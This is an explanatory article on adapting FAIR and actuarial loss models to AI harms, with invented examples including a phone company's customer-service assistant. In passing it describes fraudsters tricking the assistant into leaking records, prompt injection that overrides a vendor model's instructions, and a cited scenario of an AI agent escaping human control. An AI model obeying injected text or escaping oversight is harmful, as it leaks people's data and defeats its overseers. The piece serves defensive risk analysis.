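# Quantitative cyber risk methods applied to AI harms: FAIR and actuarial loss models

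## What cyber risk quantification is and why it is being tried on AI

Cyber risk quantification means estimating how much money an organisation could lose from security failures such as data breaches, ransomware and system outages. An analyst estimates how often losses will happen and how large they will be, then combines the two to estimate the losses over a coming period, usually a year. Companies use the result to decide how much to spend on security, and insurers use similar figures to set premiums. In the past few years, security analysts and AI safety researchers have begun applying the same methods to AI systems. Some AI failures cost the owner money in familiar ways, as when a chatbot leaks customer records, but others hurt people who have no dealings with the owner.

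The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes technology standards, defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". A loss event is an occurrence in which someone suffers a loss. Loss event frequency is the probable number of these events in a given period, and loss magnitude is the probable size of the loss when one happens. A risk figure can be useful without predicting a particular event, just as it helps a gambler to know that a pair of dice has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on double six.

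### A small worked example

In this invented example, an online shop suffers break-ins to its payment system. In any year, the shop has a 60% chance of no break-in, a 30% chance of one and a 10% chance of two. Each break-in has an 80% chance of being minor and costing $100,000, and a 20% chance of being serious and costing $1 million.

The shop can expect 0.5 break-ins a year, at an average cost of $280,000 each. Its expected annual loss, meaning the average over many years, is therefore 0.5 × $280,000 = $140,000. This figure is right for some decisions, such as whether to spend $50,000 a year on a security measure that halves the number of break-ins. The measure saves $70,000 a year on average, so it pays for itself.

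Most years cost the shop nothing and a few cost a million dollars or more, so no single year costs $140,000. To show this variation, the analyst calculates the probability of each possible yearly total and then the chance of losing more than each amount. A line plotting those chances is called a loss exceedance curve.

| Amount | Chance that the year's losses exceed it |
|---|---|
| $0 | 40% |
| $100,000 | 16% |
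| $200,000 | 9.6% |
| $1,000,000 | 3.6% |
| $1,100,000 | 0.4% |
| $2,000,000 | 0% |

The 3.6% is the chance of two break-ins (10%) multiplied by the chance that at least one of the two is serious (36%). Percentiles present the same information by starting with a probability and giving the corresponding loss. The 90th percentile of the shop's annual loss is $200,000, meaning that at least nine years in ten cost that much or less, and the 95th percentile is $1 million. For an owner with $500,000 in reserve, the important number is the 9.6% chance of a year that would bankrupt the business, which the expected annual loss doesn't show. Hardly anyone would treat a certain loss of $140,000 every year the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $140 million, though both have the same expected annual loss.

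Six possible totals fit in a table, but real inputs are ranges, such as "between $50,000 and $5 million, most likely $200,0000", which produce too many combinations to list. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a number of events at random from the frequency estimate, draws a size for each event from the magnitude estimate, and adds up the sizes to get the total loss for one simulated year. It repeats this thousands of times, then ranks the years from largest loss to smallest to get the exceedance curve. Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve* sets out this method for insurers' catastrophe models. With 10,000 simulated years, the largest loss has a 0.01% chance of being reached or exceeded in a year, the second largest 0.02%, and so on. For the shop, about 360 of 10,000 simulated years would have losses above $1 million.

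The simulation only works out what its inputs imply, including any bad assumptions. The table above assumes that the two break-ins in a bad year are unrelated. If instead one gang commits both, so that they are always equally serious, the chance of losing $2 million in a year rises from 0.4% to 2%, while the expected annual loss stays at $140,000.

Checking such estimates is also harder than making them. The Open Group asks analysts to give ranges wide enough to contain the true outcome 90% of the time, which can be tested if an analyst makes dozens of estimates a year. An estimated 3.6% chance of a very bad year is harder to test, because one quiet year is likely whether the true chance is 0.1%, 3.6% or 10%.

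### Building the estimate from parts, or from other people's losses

There are two established ways to estimate the shop's numbers. In scenario analysis, the analyst starts by describing how this particular shop could lose money, including who might attack, how often they try, how often they get through, and what the clean-up costs. The analyst then estimates each part separately, using the shop's logs where they exist and its staff's judgment where they do not.

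An actuary can estimate losses from past claims without knowing how any of the break-ins happened. If an insurer covered 1,000 similar shops last year and paid 500 claims averaging $280,000, its average loss was the same $140,000 per shop. Actuaries refine this estimate with frequency-severity models, which fit one statistical distribution to the number of claims and another to their size. They need a large group of similar policyholders and a coming year that resembles past ones.

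Scenario analysts can leave out the scenario that happens, while actuaries rely on past data that can become outdated. This happens quickly in computer security because attackers change their methods once defenders catch on. Data is also scarce for the losses that matter most. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 review of the field that found a serious shortage of data on cyber losses, especially rare and expensive ones, partly because firms keep their breaches to themselves. In practice, people combine the two approaches. Scenario analysts without their own loss records use industry figures, and insurers with no recent hurricanes in their data simulate some.

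Actuarial modelling is much older than probabilistic scenario analysis. It developed with life insurance, where tables of deaths by age, such as the one Edmond Halley published in 1693, made it possible to price annuities. Probabilistic scenario analysis came from engineering. Touzet and colleagues trace its large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke nuclear accidents down into sequences of component failures and estimated the probability of each failure. The approach gained standing after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which equipment faults and human errors combined in a way that was hard to foresee with older methods of safety analysis.

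### How FAIR became a standard

The best-known scenario method in security is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which splits frequency and magnitude into smaller factors that an analyst can estimate one at a time. According to *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk*, Jack Jones began work on it in 2001, while he was head of information security at the American insurer Nationwide. In an interview for the FAIR Institute's *State of the FAIR Movement* (2024), Jones traces it to a meeting where a hostile executive asked how much risk the security budget would remove in financial terms. Jones had no answer. He looked up "risk" in a dictionary, chose the definition "exposure to loss", took exposure to mean frequency and loss to mean magnitude, and kept asking what drives each. He also recalls that the number of issues his team rated "high risk" fell by a factor of ten once they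 used the method. That drop is an improvement only if the issues no longer rated "high risk" had been overrated before.

Jones's company, Risk Management Insight, published an introduction to FAIR in November 2006. He and the company's chief executive, Alex Hutton, then contributed the method to The Open Group, according to the acknowledgements in the consortium's *Risk Management* (2011). The Open Group announced work on a standard in mid-2008. Security Today's *Open Group Seeks Universal Risk Management Taxonomy* (2008) says it did so because risk analysis had been more art than science, and because managers and technical staff used words like "threat" and "vulnerability" to mean different things. The Risk Taxonomy standard, which defines the terms, came out in January 2009, and the Risk Analysis standard, which describes the procedure, in October 2013. The current versions of both date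 from November 2021.

### What the numbers were meant to replace

Before FAIR, security teams rated each risk high, medium or low, or scored its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores. Many organisations still do this. They usually display the results on a heat map, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, shaded from green to red.

The Open Group makes three complaints about this method. First, "severe" means different things to different people. Second, defining the bands helps, but an estimate can still straddle them. For example, if a score of 1 means a probability of up to 20% and a score of 2 means 21 to 40%, no score fits an estimate of 15 to 35%. Third, multiplying the scores is invalid because a 5 is not five times as bad as a 1. This last complaint is the most serious. A nuisance that costs $1,000 every month might score 5 for likelihood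 and 1 for impact, while a 1% annual chance of losing $50 million might score 1 and 5. Both risks get a total score of 5, but their expected annual losses are $12,000 and $500,000.

Managers still like colour ratings, and the standard includes a sample scale for converting dollar amounts back into labels. On that scale, the online shop's $140,000 is a "moderate" risk, a label that again hides the one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy.

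One argument for ratings is that a figure like $140,000 suggests knowledge nobody has when evidence is very thin. This argument is stronger for AI than for ordinary security. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. Their paper also describes a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to estimate AI risks in coarse bands, each with stated odds, on the grounds that novel and rare events can't be estimated more finely. Bands with stated odds avoid the first complaint above and are closer to a wide FAIR range than to a red-amber-green rating.

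### Where the NIST frameworks stand

Many organisations encounter risk management through the voluntary but widely used frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024) groups the outcomes of good security work under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Two of these outcomes are that the organisation has a standardised method for calculating and prioritising its cybersecurity risks, and that it has recorded the likelihood and impact of the threats it faces. The framework "does not prescribe how outcomes should be achieved" and names no method for these two, so either a FAIR analysis or a heat map would satisfy both. In 2016, The Open Group published a guide to using FAIR for this purpose.

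The counterpart for AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is also organised into functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and also has no formula for loss. NIST is revising it. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but none of those changes affects how to calculate a loss. KPMG (2026) reports that NIST has also drafted a profile that extends the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and that it envisages organisations using all three documents together. An organisation that follows all three fully will have a well-organised list of AI risks but will still need its own method for estimating losses.

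### Why try it on AI

Much of what developers measure about AI risk is capability, such as how well a model performs on a test of hacking skill or laboratory knowledge. Touzet and colleagues point out that such a score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. It does not measure how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed or what the victims would lose. Cyber risk methods estimate the frequency and magnitude of such losses. Outside pressure is another reason to try these methods on AI. Insurers want cyber risk in financial terms, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers who sign it to model systemic risks.

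FAIR's promoters think extending it to AI is a small step. Jones told the FAIR Institute, the nonprofit that promotes the method, that FAIR works for any adverse scenario, including bad decisions by a biased or poisoned model, provided the analyst defines the scenario carefully. The institute has published a five-step version for generative AI. It also reports that two analysts at the file-storage company Dropbox used FAIR on AI risks to the security and privacy of the company's products, and that one of them concluded AI was "really not that new or special". That conclusion is plausible for those risks, because a leak through a chatbot costs Dropbox money in much the same way as a leak through a misconfigured server.

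AI harms are harder to quantify with these methods when the losses don't fall on the system's owner. Suppose a developer releases a model, and criminals use it to write phishing messages that steal the savings of people who have never used the product. The victims may lose millions while the developer loses nothing. A FAIR analysis counts the losses of one party, the primary stakeholder, which is normally the organisation doing the analysis. The Open Group uses the example of a payment processor whose breach exposes cardholders to fraud. The cardholders' harm enters the analysis when they sue the processor, or when it pays for credit monitoring to appease them. This raises the question of whether these methods can estimate harm to third parties who never seek compensation.

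Other harms don't occur on a particular date. Touzet and colleagues imagine a government that uses AI to allocate health care and welfare, with decisions so opaque that the public gradually stops trusting the system. Each person's share of the damage is small. Scenario analysts are supposed to start by defining a countable loss event, and actuaries start by counting claims, so it is unclear whether either approach can handle harm spread thinly over millions of people.

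Other possible AI harms are catastrophes without precedent. An example from the same paper is the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent, which goes on to acquire resources and pursue its own goals, with consequences across the world. Insurers have no claims data for such an event. The Open Group advises analysts to choose probable scenarios and avoid "speculative, highly improbable ones". That is sound advice for an organization dividing up a security budget, but it would exclude the scenario that worries many AI safety researchers most. It remains an open question whether an estimate with no loss data behind it can be good enough to act on.

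## Running a FAIR analysis on an AI system

A FAIR analyst uses the factors in The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* and follows the five stages in its *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*. The analyst describes the loss, estimates how often it will happen, estimates what it will cost, combines the two estimates, and works out how much a new safeguard would save.

In this invented example, a phone company runs an AI customer-service agent that can look up accounts and answer questions about them. The agent sometimes gives a customer's records to the wrong person, and the company wants to know how much that could cost it in a year.

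### Describing a countable loss

"The assistant might leak data" is too vague to estimate, since two analysts could count different numbers of leaks in the same year. The Open Group asks for a sentence that names who bears the loss, what is at risk, who or what threatens it, and what happens. Here the sentence might be "A fraudster posing as a customer persuades the assistant to reveal that customer's records, and the phone company bears the resulting loss."

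The company is the primary stakeholder. An asset is information or an information system that loses value or creates a liability when someone breaches it, and here the asset is the records. A threat agent is anything that can act against an asset and do harm. A threat community is a group of similar threat agents, here fraudsters who use the chat window. Each disclosure to one wrong person counts as one loss event.

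Analysts keep each scenario narrow. An outage of the assistant needs a separate analysis because lost sales have little to do with privacy claims. Copying of the whole customer database by an employee also needs its own analysis, because employees have different access and face different safeguards.

The Open Group also requires that someone observe the loss. Until the company discovers a leak, it counts only as a "threat event", an action against the asset. This makes sense for a company's accounts but is awkward for language models, which can fail in ways that hide the error, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out. If the assistant leaks records all year and nobody notices, the company will count zero loss events and may conclude that the assistant is safe.

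### Estimating how often it happens

FAIR arranges its factors as a tree, so an analyst who can't estimate one factor can estimate the two beneath it instead. This is the frequency half of the tree, with the phone company's figures.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss event frequency | Successful attempts in a year | 0.8 |
| Threat event frequency | All attempts in a year, successful or not | 40 |
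| Contact frequency | Times a year that a threat agent reaches the asset | 400 |
| Probability of action | Chance that a threat agent who reaches the asset then acts | 10% |
| Vulnerability | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% |
| Threat capability | The attacker's skill and resources, as a percentile of all attackers | Not needed |
| Resistance strength | The percentile of attackers that the safeguards can hold off | Not needed |

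Contact frequency times probability of action gives threat event frequency (400 × 10% = 40), and threat event frequency times vulnerability gives loss event frequency (40 × 2% = 0.8, or four leaks every five years). The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) calls vulnerability "susceptibility", which The Open Group accepts as a synonym.

Analysts start at the top of the tree and move down only when they can't estimate a factor directly. A company with years of records on the same kind of leak can estimate loss event frequency directly, but one with a new AI product usually can't. Even an older product may have changed too much for its records to be useful. In the example, chat logs show about 40 impersonation attempts a year, and testers who imitate the fraudsters succeed 2% of the time.

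Probability of action depends on what the attacker expects to gain, how much effort the attempt takes and how likely the attacker is to get caught. All three could differ between the assistant and the human call centre it replaces. If a fraudster can open a hundred chats in an evening at no cost, the call centre's fraud figures will be too low for the assistant.

Threat capability and resistance strength are the hardest factors to estimate. A resistance strength at the 80th percentile means that the safeguards stop the weakest 80% of attackers. A computer repeatedly draws one value from the range given for each factor, and the vulnerability is the share of draws in which capability is higher than resistance. The Open Group compares resistance strength to the strength rating of a rope, but concedes that security has no scale as well defined as pounds per square inch. Neither factor is needed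 in this example, because the testers' 2% success rate can be used as the vulnerability.

### Estimating what it costs

The Open Group sorts costs into six forms of loss. For the phone company they might look like this:

- **Productivity:** staff answer phones while the assistant is offline, or the company loses sales.
- **Response:** engineers investigate, lawyers advise and the company notifies customers.
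- **Replacement:** the company replaces a damaged asset or covers losses from fraud.
- **Fines and judgments:** a regulator fines the company, or a customer wins or settles a lawsuit.
- **Competitive advantage:** a rival learns something that had set the company apart, such as a pricing plan.
- **Reputation:** customers leave, the share price falls or borrowing becomes more expensive.

Primary loss is the direct cost of the event. Suppose each leak costs the company $15,000 in productivity, $35,000 in response and $10,000 in replacement, for a total of $60,000.

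Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions. When customers sue or a regulator opens a case, The Open Group treats them as new threat agents acting against the company's money and reputation. The analyst estimates the secondary loss event frequency, which despite its name is the probability that a leak sets off such a reaction, and then the cost if it does. Suppose one leak in four leads to a secondary loss of $1.2 million, made up of $500,000 in fines and judgments, $200,000 in further response costs and $500,000 in lost business.

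The average cost of a leak is then $60,000 + 25% × $1.2 million = $360,000. At 0.8 leaks a year, the expected loss is $288,000 a year.

Secondary loss accounts for $300,000 of the $360,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the 25% chance that a leak leads to a reaction. If that chance were 15%, the expected loss would fall to $240,000. The probability is hard to estimate because it depends on how the news gets out, whether the company took reasonable care, and how the press and regulators see it. Losses can also cascade as more people react. The Open Group's example is the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002.

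Outsiders can't react to a leak they don't know about, so if a customer loses $20,000 to identity theft and never traces it to the assistant, that loss adds nothing to the total.

### Using ranges

The Open Group asks for a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each factor, rather than a single figure. For example, an analyst might estimate 10 to 100 attempts, most likely 40, and a success rate of 0.5% to 5%, most likely 2%.

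FAIR analysts often turn three such numbers into a PERT distribution, a smooth curve that peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at both ends. It comes from a project-planning technique developed in 1958, and FAIR Institute stresses that analysts are free to use other distributions. With minimum a, most likely value m and maximum b, its mean is:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The mean number of attempts is (10 + 160 + 100) / 6 = 45, and the mean success rate is (0.5 + 8 + 5) / 6 = 2.25%. Multiplying them gives 1.0125 leaks a year. At $360,000 per leak, the expected loss is $364,500 a year.

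That is 27% more than before, although the most likely values haven't changed, because both ranges extend further above those values than below them. The number of attempts could be 60 above the most likely value but only 30 below it, which raises the mean from 40 to 45. A symmetric range of 10 to 70 attempts would have left the mean at 40. The means for attempts and success rate are each 12.5% above the most likely value, so their product is about 27% higher (1.125 × 1.125 ≈ 1.27).

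PERT can also understate the extremes. A PERT curve never produces a result above the maximum, although The Open Group's 90% ranges leave a 5% chance of one. If the analyst enters 10, 40 and 100 into software that doesn't correct for this, the simulation will give a 5% chance of more than about 74 attempts, when the analyst meant a 5% chance of more than 100. Other distributions allow for extreme results, and The Open Group suggests a log-normal curve for losses that might have a "fat tail", meaning a small chance of a very large loss.

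### Simulating and reporting

A Monte Carlo simulation with these ranges, and with the two costs fixed at $60,000 and $1.2 million, gives roughly these results:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a year with no loss | 41% |
| Median annual loss | $60,000 |
| Average annual loss | $364,500 |
| Chance of at least one secondary loss | 22% |
| 90th percentile of annual loss | $1.32 million |

A full analysis would also put ranges on the costs, which would widen the spread of results. The Open Group lets the analyst choose which of these numbers to report based on the decision at hand, but asks that results be no more precise than the inputs. The analyst should tell the phone company's board "about $400,000 a year on average, with a one-in-five chance of a loss above $1 million".

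The last stage is to change the inputs to estimate how much a safeguard would save. Putting the assistant behind a login reduces contact, and a warning that the company records and reports fraud may deter some of the people who still reach it. A second identity check reduces vulnerability, and a good plan for handling leaks reduces their cost. If the identity check halves the success rate, it saves about $182,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying at $100,000 a year.

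FAIR has two labels for risks where losses are low but may not stay low. A risk is "fragile" if attacks are common and only one safeguard keeps losses down. It is "unstable" if losses are low only because few people have attempted an attack, and no safeguard would stop them. The fraud risk from a newly launched assistant could easily be unstable, since few attacks in the first months may only mean that fraudsters haven't found it yet.

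### Training people to estimate

People have to estimate the ranges, and they tend to make them too narrow. FAIR addresses this with calibration. The FAIR Institute's *You DO Have Enough Data for a Quantitative Risk Analysis* quotes Jack Jones and Jack Freund's textbook, which defines calibration as "a method for gauging and improving a person's ability to estimate effectively".

The analyst starts with an absurdly wide range, such as zero to a million attempts a year, then rules out values that can't be right. Starting wide helps because people who begin with a best guess often stay too close to it. Breaking the question into parts can help too. Someone with no idea how many attempts to expect may know roughly how many chats the assistant handles and what share of calls to the old call centre were fraudulent.

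An imaginary bet then tests the range. The analyst can either win $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it, while one who prefers to bet on the range should narrow it. The range is right when the analyst has no preference. In FAIR Institute's *Calibrated Estimation for FAIR™ Cyber Risk Quantitative Analysis*, an analyst knows of at least one or two network intrusions a year and is confident that there are no more than two a quarter, or eight a year. After the bet, the analyst settles on a range of 0.5 to 6 a year.

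A trainer can check progress by asking for 90% ranges on questions with known answers, such as the wingspan of a Boeing 787. On ten questions, a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain about nine of the answers, and would contain six or fewer only about 1% of the time.

It is less clear how well this skill carries over to AI. Trainees learn the correct wingspan immediately, but an analyst who is wrong about the assistant's leak rate may not find out for years, and by then the company may have replaced the model twice.

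### FAIR-AIR, the version for generative AI

The FAIR Institute's five-step version for generative AI goes by the name FAIR-AIR. Lebo, in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, sets out the steps:

1. Work out which kinds of generative AI risk the organisation faces.
2. Write loss scenarios for each, with a threat, an asset and an effect.
3. Estimate their frequency and magnitude with FAIR, using internal or industry data.
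4. Find what drives the largest risks and decide how to treat them.
5. Compare the options and choose.

For the first step, the playbook lists five "vectors", or routes by which generative AI creates risk: shadow AI (tools that staff use without approval), building a foundation model, hosting a model, using a vendor-managed model, and active cyber attack. The phone company's assistant would probably come under hosted or managed models. For cyber attack, one driver is how often staff with access to sensitive data click on phishing links.

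The calculation in step three is ordinary FAIR, so FAIR-AIR mostly adds help with thinking of scenarios. Its sample result is a 5% probability that employees will leak sensitive information through a tool like ChatGPT in the next year, costing $5 million. This is clear and countable, and implies an expected loss of $250,000. But it gives a single value for the cost where The Open Group would want a range, so a manager can't tell whether $5 million is the cost of a typical leak or the worst case.

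The institute has since extended FAIR-AIR to companies that buy AI from others. FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* argues that a security certificate, which describes a vendor on one date, is a poor guide to AI products whose risks keep changing. It adds three threats to the usual list:

- **Prompt injection:** someone feeds the vendor's AI text that overrides its instructions.
- **Model inversion and membership inference:** an attacker questions a model to reconstruct its training data, or to learn whether a particular record was in it.
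- **Stochastic failure:** the system occasionally makes things up or gives biased answers.

It also sorts vendors into three tiers, so that a company spends most of its effort on the suppliers it depends on most. Providers of large language models are in the top tier, where the checks include simulated attacks and continuous monitoring. AI features in ordinary office software are in the bottom tier and get basic checks on access and data handling. This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget, but it doesn't supply the estimates a FAIR analysis needs. A buyer still has to estimate how often a vendor's model will make something up, and the vendor probably has better data on this.

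The FAIR Institute's *Managing the Lethal Trifecta of Third-Party & Agentic AI Risk* announces a further session on AI regulation and vendors and recommends a security framework from the software company Databricks that lists 35 newly identified technical risks.

### Which AI losses fit

FAIR works well when an AI failure resembles a familiar security failure, such as an attacker tricking an AI assistant into revealing records, staff pasting trade secrets into a chatbot, or a vendor's model going offline for a day. The company can count these events, and it pays for them.

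FAIR's vocabulary fits less well when the system makes a mistake and nobody is attacking it. Suppose an honest customer asks about a bill and the assistant pulls up a stranger's account. FAIR allows for this in principle. The Open Group lists error and failure as types of threat event alongside malicious acts and natural events, and one of its examples is a technician who trips over a power cord. But the threat agent is hard to identify in the billing case. The customer did nothing wrong. The assistant could be the threat agent, since the FAIR Institute's definition includes technology, but then probability of action makes little sense, because the assistant isn't weighing what it might gain from the leak against the risk of getting caught. The Open Group mentions "artificially intelligent" threat agents, but it means malicious programs, which it regards as extensions of the people who made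 them.

Resistance strength has a similar problem, because it ranks safeguards by the share of attackers they can stop. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) proposes counting an AI system's accuracy and robustness towards its resistance strength. This works as a rough analogy, but the scales differ, so answering 95% of questions correctly does not mean stopping 95% of attackers. When a harm involves no attacker, there is also no attacker capability to compare the model's accuracy with.

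The analyst can avoid both problems by estimating at a higher level of the tree. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 account questions a year and pulls up the wrong account once in every 100,000. That makes two leaks a year, about twice as many as the fraudsters cause, and the analyst doesn't have to name a threat agent. Measuring such a low error rate is difficult, though. If testers run 10,000 conversations and see no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 60 leaks a year.

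The term "asset" is hard to apply when the assistant gives bad advice. If it promises a refund that the company doesn't offer, no records leak and nothing breaks down. An analyst can call this a failure of integrity, the security term for information being correct and unaltered, and count the cost of honouring the promise. A hiring system that unfairly marks down older applicants is a harder case, because it may be working as its builders intended. Enríquez accounts for such harms through the fines that regulators might impose, on the grounds that harm to people's rights is hard to price directly. This method estimates what discrimination might cost the employer. When an AI harm builds up gradually, there may be no event to count.

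### Criticisms and replies

The oldest complaint, made within a year of FAIR's publication, is that analysts make up the inputs. A reader commenting on TaoSecurity's *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) accepts that FAIR analysts usually lack real data and that bad inputs produce bad results, but denies that the inputs are arbitrary, because the method draws on what experts know. JP Morgan's security chief, Rohan Amin, makes a similar complaint in *Modelling cyber risk*, an article by the trade publication Risk.net, calling an estimate of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess".

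Jones has replied to this many times. In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just "Guessing"?*, he describes asking audience members how tall he is. They say about six feet, but won't bet $1,000 on it. When he asks for a range they would bet their lives on, they say something like one inch to ten feet. They have no more information than before, but their answer now accounts for their uncertainty, which he thinks is what separates an estimate from a guess. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones Talks Cyber Risk Measurement Best Practices at RSA Conference 2023*, he also says that a lack of data is never a legitimate reason to avoid measuring risk.

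The height example makes estimation look easier than it is. Everyone in the audience has seen thousands of adults, while few people have seen even a dozen AI systems leak records. Jones admits that estimating a cyber loss differs from estimating a height but says the differences don't matter in the end. In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing Part 3 of 3*, he also agrees that experts can miss important subtleties, but argues that calibrated numbers are still always better than ratings like "medium". They probably are usually better, if only because other people can see and challenge the assumptions, but that doesn't make them good enough for every decision.

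Another complaint is false precision. Jones agrees that precision is the wrong goal, and in *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says* he tells banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy. In FAIR, an estimate is accurate if the true value falls inside the range, so an unsure analyst should give a wider range. But widening a range can greatly change the result. If the phone company's analyst decides that the fraudsters' success rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, with 2% still the most likely, the expected loss rises from $364,500 to about $759,000, even though only the analyst's uncertainty has changed. The new figure may well be better, but it now depends mostly on the 20%, the number the analyst knows least about.

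FAIR's assumption of independence is a more technical problem. The Open Group assumes that the risk factors are "independently identically distributed". This can't be literally true, because a number of attempts and a cost in dollars don't follow the same distribution. In practice, the simulation draws each factor independently of the others and treats every event as a new draw from the same distributions.

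In practice, the factors are often correlated. For example, attackers may also be more skilled in years with more attempts. If the number of attempts and the success rate always rose and fell together, the phone company's expected loss would be $414,000 instead of $364,500.

Attempts also affect one another. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, attackers trying to get past an AI phishing detector use what they learned from 100 failed attempts to design the 101st. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

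This matters especially for AI, because a trick that works on the assistant once may work every time. With the single figures of 40 attempts and 2% success, the 2% could mean that each attempt has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, or that in one year out of 50 somebody finds a trick, shares it, and all 40 attempts succeed. The expected loss is $288,000 either way, but in the second case 49 years out of 50 cost nothing and the other costs about $14.4 million.

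One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which the value of one factor can change the odds for another. *Dynamic real-time risk analytics of uncontrollable states in complex internet of things* (2019) reports that Wang and colleagues found such a network more accurate in cases that FAIR can't model accurately. But a Bayesian network doesn't correct bad inputs, and it needs more of them, since the analyst must also estimate how strongly the factors affect one another. The FAIR standard leaves the choice of distributions and calculations to the analyst, who can therefore add these links, though the default is to leave them out.

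The last major criticism is that hardly anyone has checked whether FAIR's forecasts come true. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, note that FAIR has no complete procedure for gathering an organisation's data or for validating the distributions an analyst picks. They instead used a statistical model with 12 weeks of security data from about 111,000 computers at 23 organisations. Each week, they estimated every machine's chance of being involved in a security incident the following week, and they compared the estimates with what happened.

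Given one machine that later had an incident and one that didn't, the model ranked the first as riskier about 90% of the time. It was also more than 99.8% accurate, but a model that always predicted "no incident" would have done about as well, because only 0.134% of the weekly records involved an incident. More importantly, its predicted probabilities were close to the observed incident rates.

This shows that people can test frequency estimates when events are common and well recorded, but not that FAIR's estimates would pass. The study also leaves out costs and defers the links between machines to later work. A similar test for AI assistants would need chat logs from many companies, with every leak labelled.

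The Open Group replies that no method has good data on rare events, and that a long period without an event is itself some evidence. That is true, but the evidence is weak when the event is rare. Jones argues in *Attacking FAIR* that companies exhaust themselves looking for perfect data, when the first few pieces of evidence reduce uncertainty the most. This is good advice for finishing an analysis, but it doesn't show how accurate the result is.

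### Checking someone else's analysis

Jones warns in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones FAIRCON Message to Cyber Risk Management Profession* that it is easy to produce numbers that look reasonable to outsiders but that nobody could defend. A reviewer can catch many of these numbers without special software.

The worked example in Enríquez's paper is good practice. In it, criminals tamper with the data behind an AI selection system so that it favours men over women. These are the inputs:

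| Factor | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Threat capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Resistance strength | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Primary loss | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of secondary loss | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Secondary loss | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

From 1,000 simulated years, Enríquez reports an average annual loss of $55,884.

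A reviewer can start by recalculating the annual loss with PERT means. There are about 5.2 attacks a year, and each successful one costs about $4,200 plus 80% of $8,300, or roughly $10,800. If every attack succeeded, the total would be about $56,000 a year, almost exactly the simulation's result. The arithmetic is fine, but the inputs imply that nearly every attack succeeds, because the strongest safeguards in the input ranges stop only the weakest 30% of attackers, and almost all the attackers in this scenario are more capable than that. Enríquez may have intended this for a simple illustration. In a real analysis, the reviewer should ask whether the company's defences are really that weak.

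The next step is to check where the numbers came from. The Open Group wants a source and a reason for every estimate, whether it comes from system logs, staff or industry figures. Enríquez's inputs are illustrative and have no sources, so the result is only illustrative too. The result of $55,884 is also too precise, since inputs like "$4,000" and "5 attacks" support an answer of about $60,000.

Reviewers should also look closely at any figure described as a worst case. Enríquez drops the lowest and highest 10% of simulated years and then takes the 95th percentile of the rest, which gives a "worst annual loss" of $81,589. That is the 86th percentile of all the simulated years, so losses are higher in about one year in seven. It is also lower than the paper's ordinary 90th percentile, $87,879. If a company set aside $81,589 believing it covered 95% of years, its losses would exceed that amount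 almost three times as often as it expected.

When the reviewer and analyst still disagree about an input, The Open Group suggests running the analysis with both values. Suppose a colleague at the phone company thinks 15% of leaks would lead to a secondary loss, not 25% as the analyst estimated. The expected loss falls from $364,500 to $243,000, and the second identity check now saves about $121,000 a year. The check costs $100,000, so the company should buy it whichever estimate is right. At 5%, it would save only about $61,000, and the company would need better evidence before deciding.

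## Building an actuarial loss model from breach costs and insurance claims

The phone company's FAIR analyst had to estimate how many fraudsters would try to fool the assistant and how often they would succeed. An insurer that covers a thousand companies can use its claims data instead.

### From claims to a price

In this invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 firms for a year. The firms make 20 claims averaging $250,000, so the insurer pays out $5 million.

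The actuary first chooses an exposure base, the quantity that losses are divided by to give a rate. The simplest is the number of insured firms, with a firm that joins halfway through the year counting as half. If 1,000 firms have $5 million in claims, the pure premium is $5,000, the amount each firm would have to pay to cover only the claims. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) splits the cost per policy into frequency, the number of claims per policy, and severity, the average cost per claim. In this example, multiplying a frequency of 2% by a severity of $250,000 gives the same $5,000.

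A good exposure base rises and falls with expected losses. Counting firms is crude because large firms lose more. In Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study*, which covers 38,181 paid US claims, the median loss was about $38,000 for firms with revenue under $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. Insurers therefore usually also base premiums on revenue. For an AI assistant, a better base might be the number of conversations it handles. If the phone company's assistant handles twice as many, it will probably leak about twice as often, even though the insurer still covers one firm.

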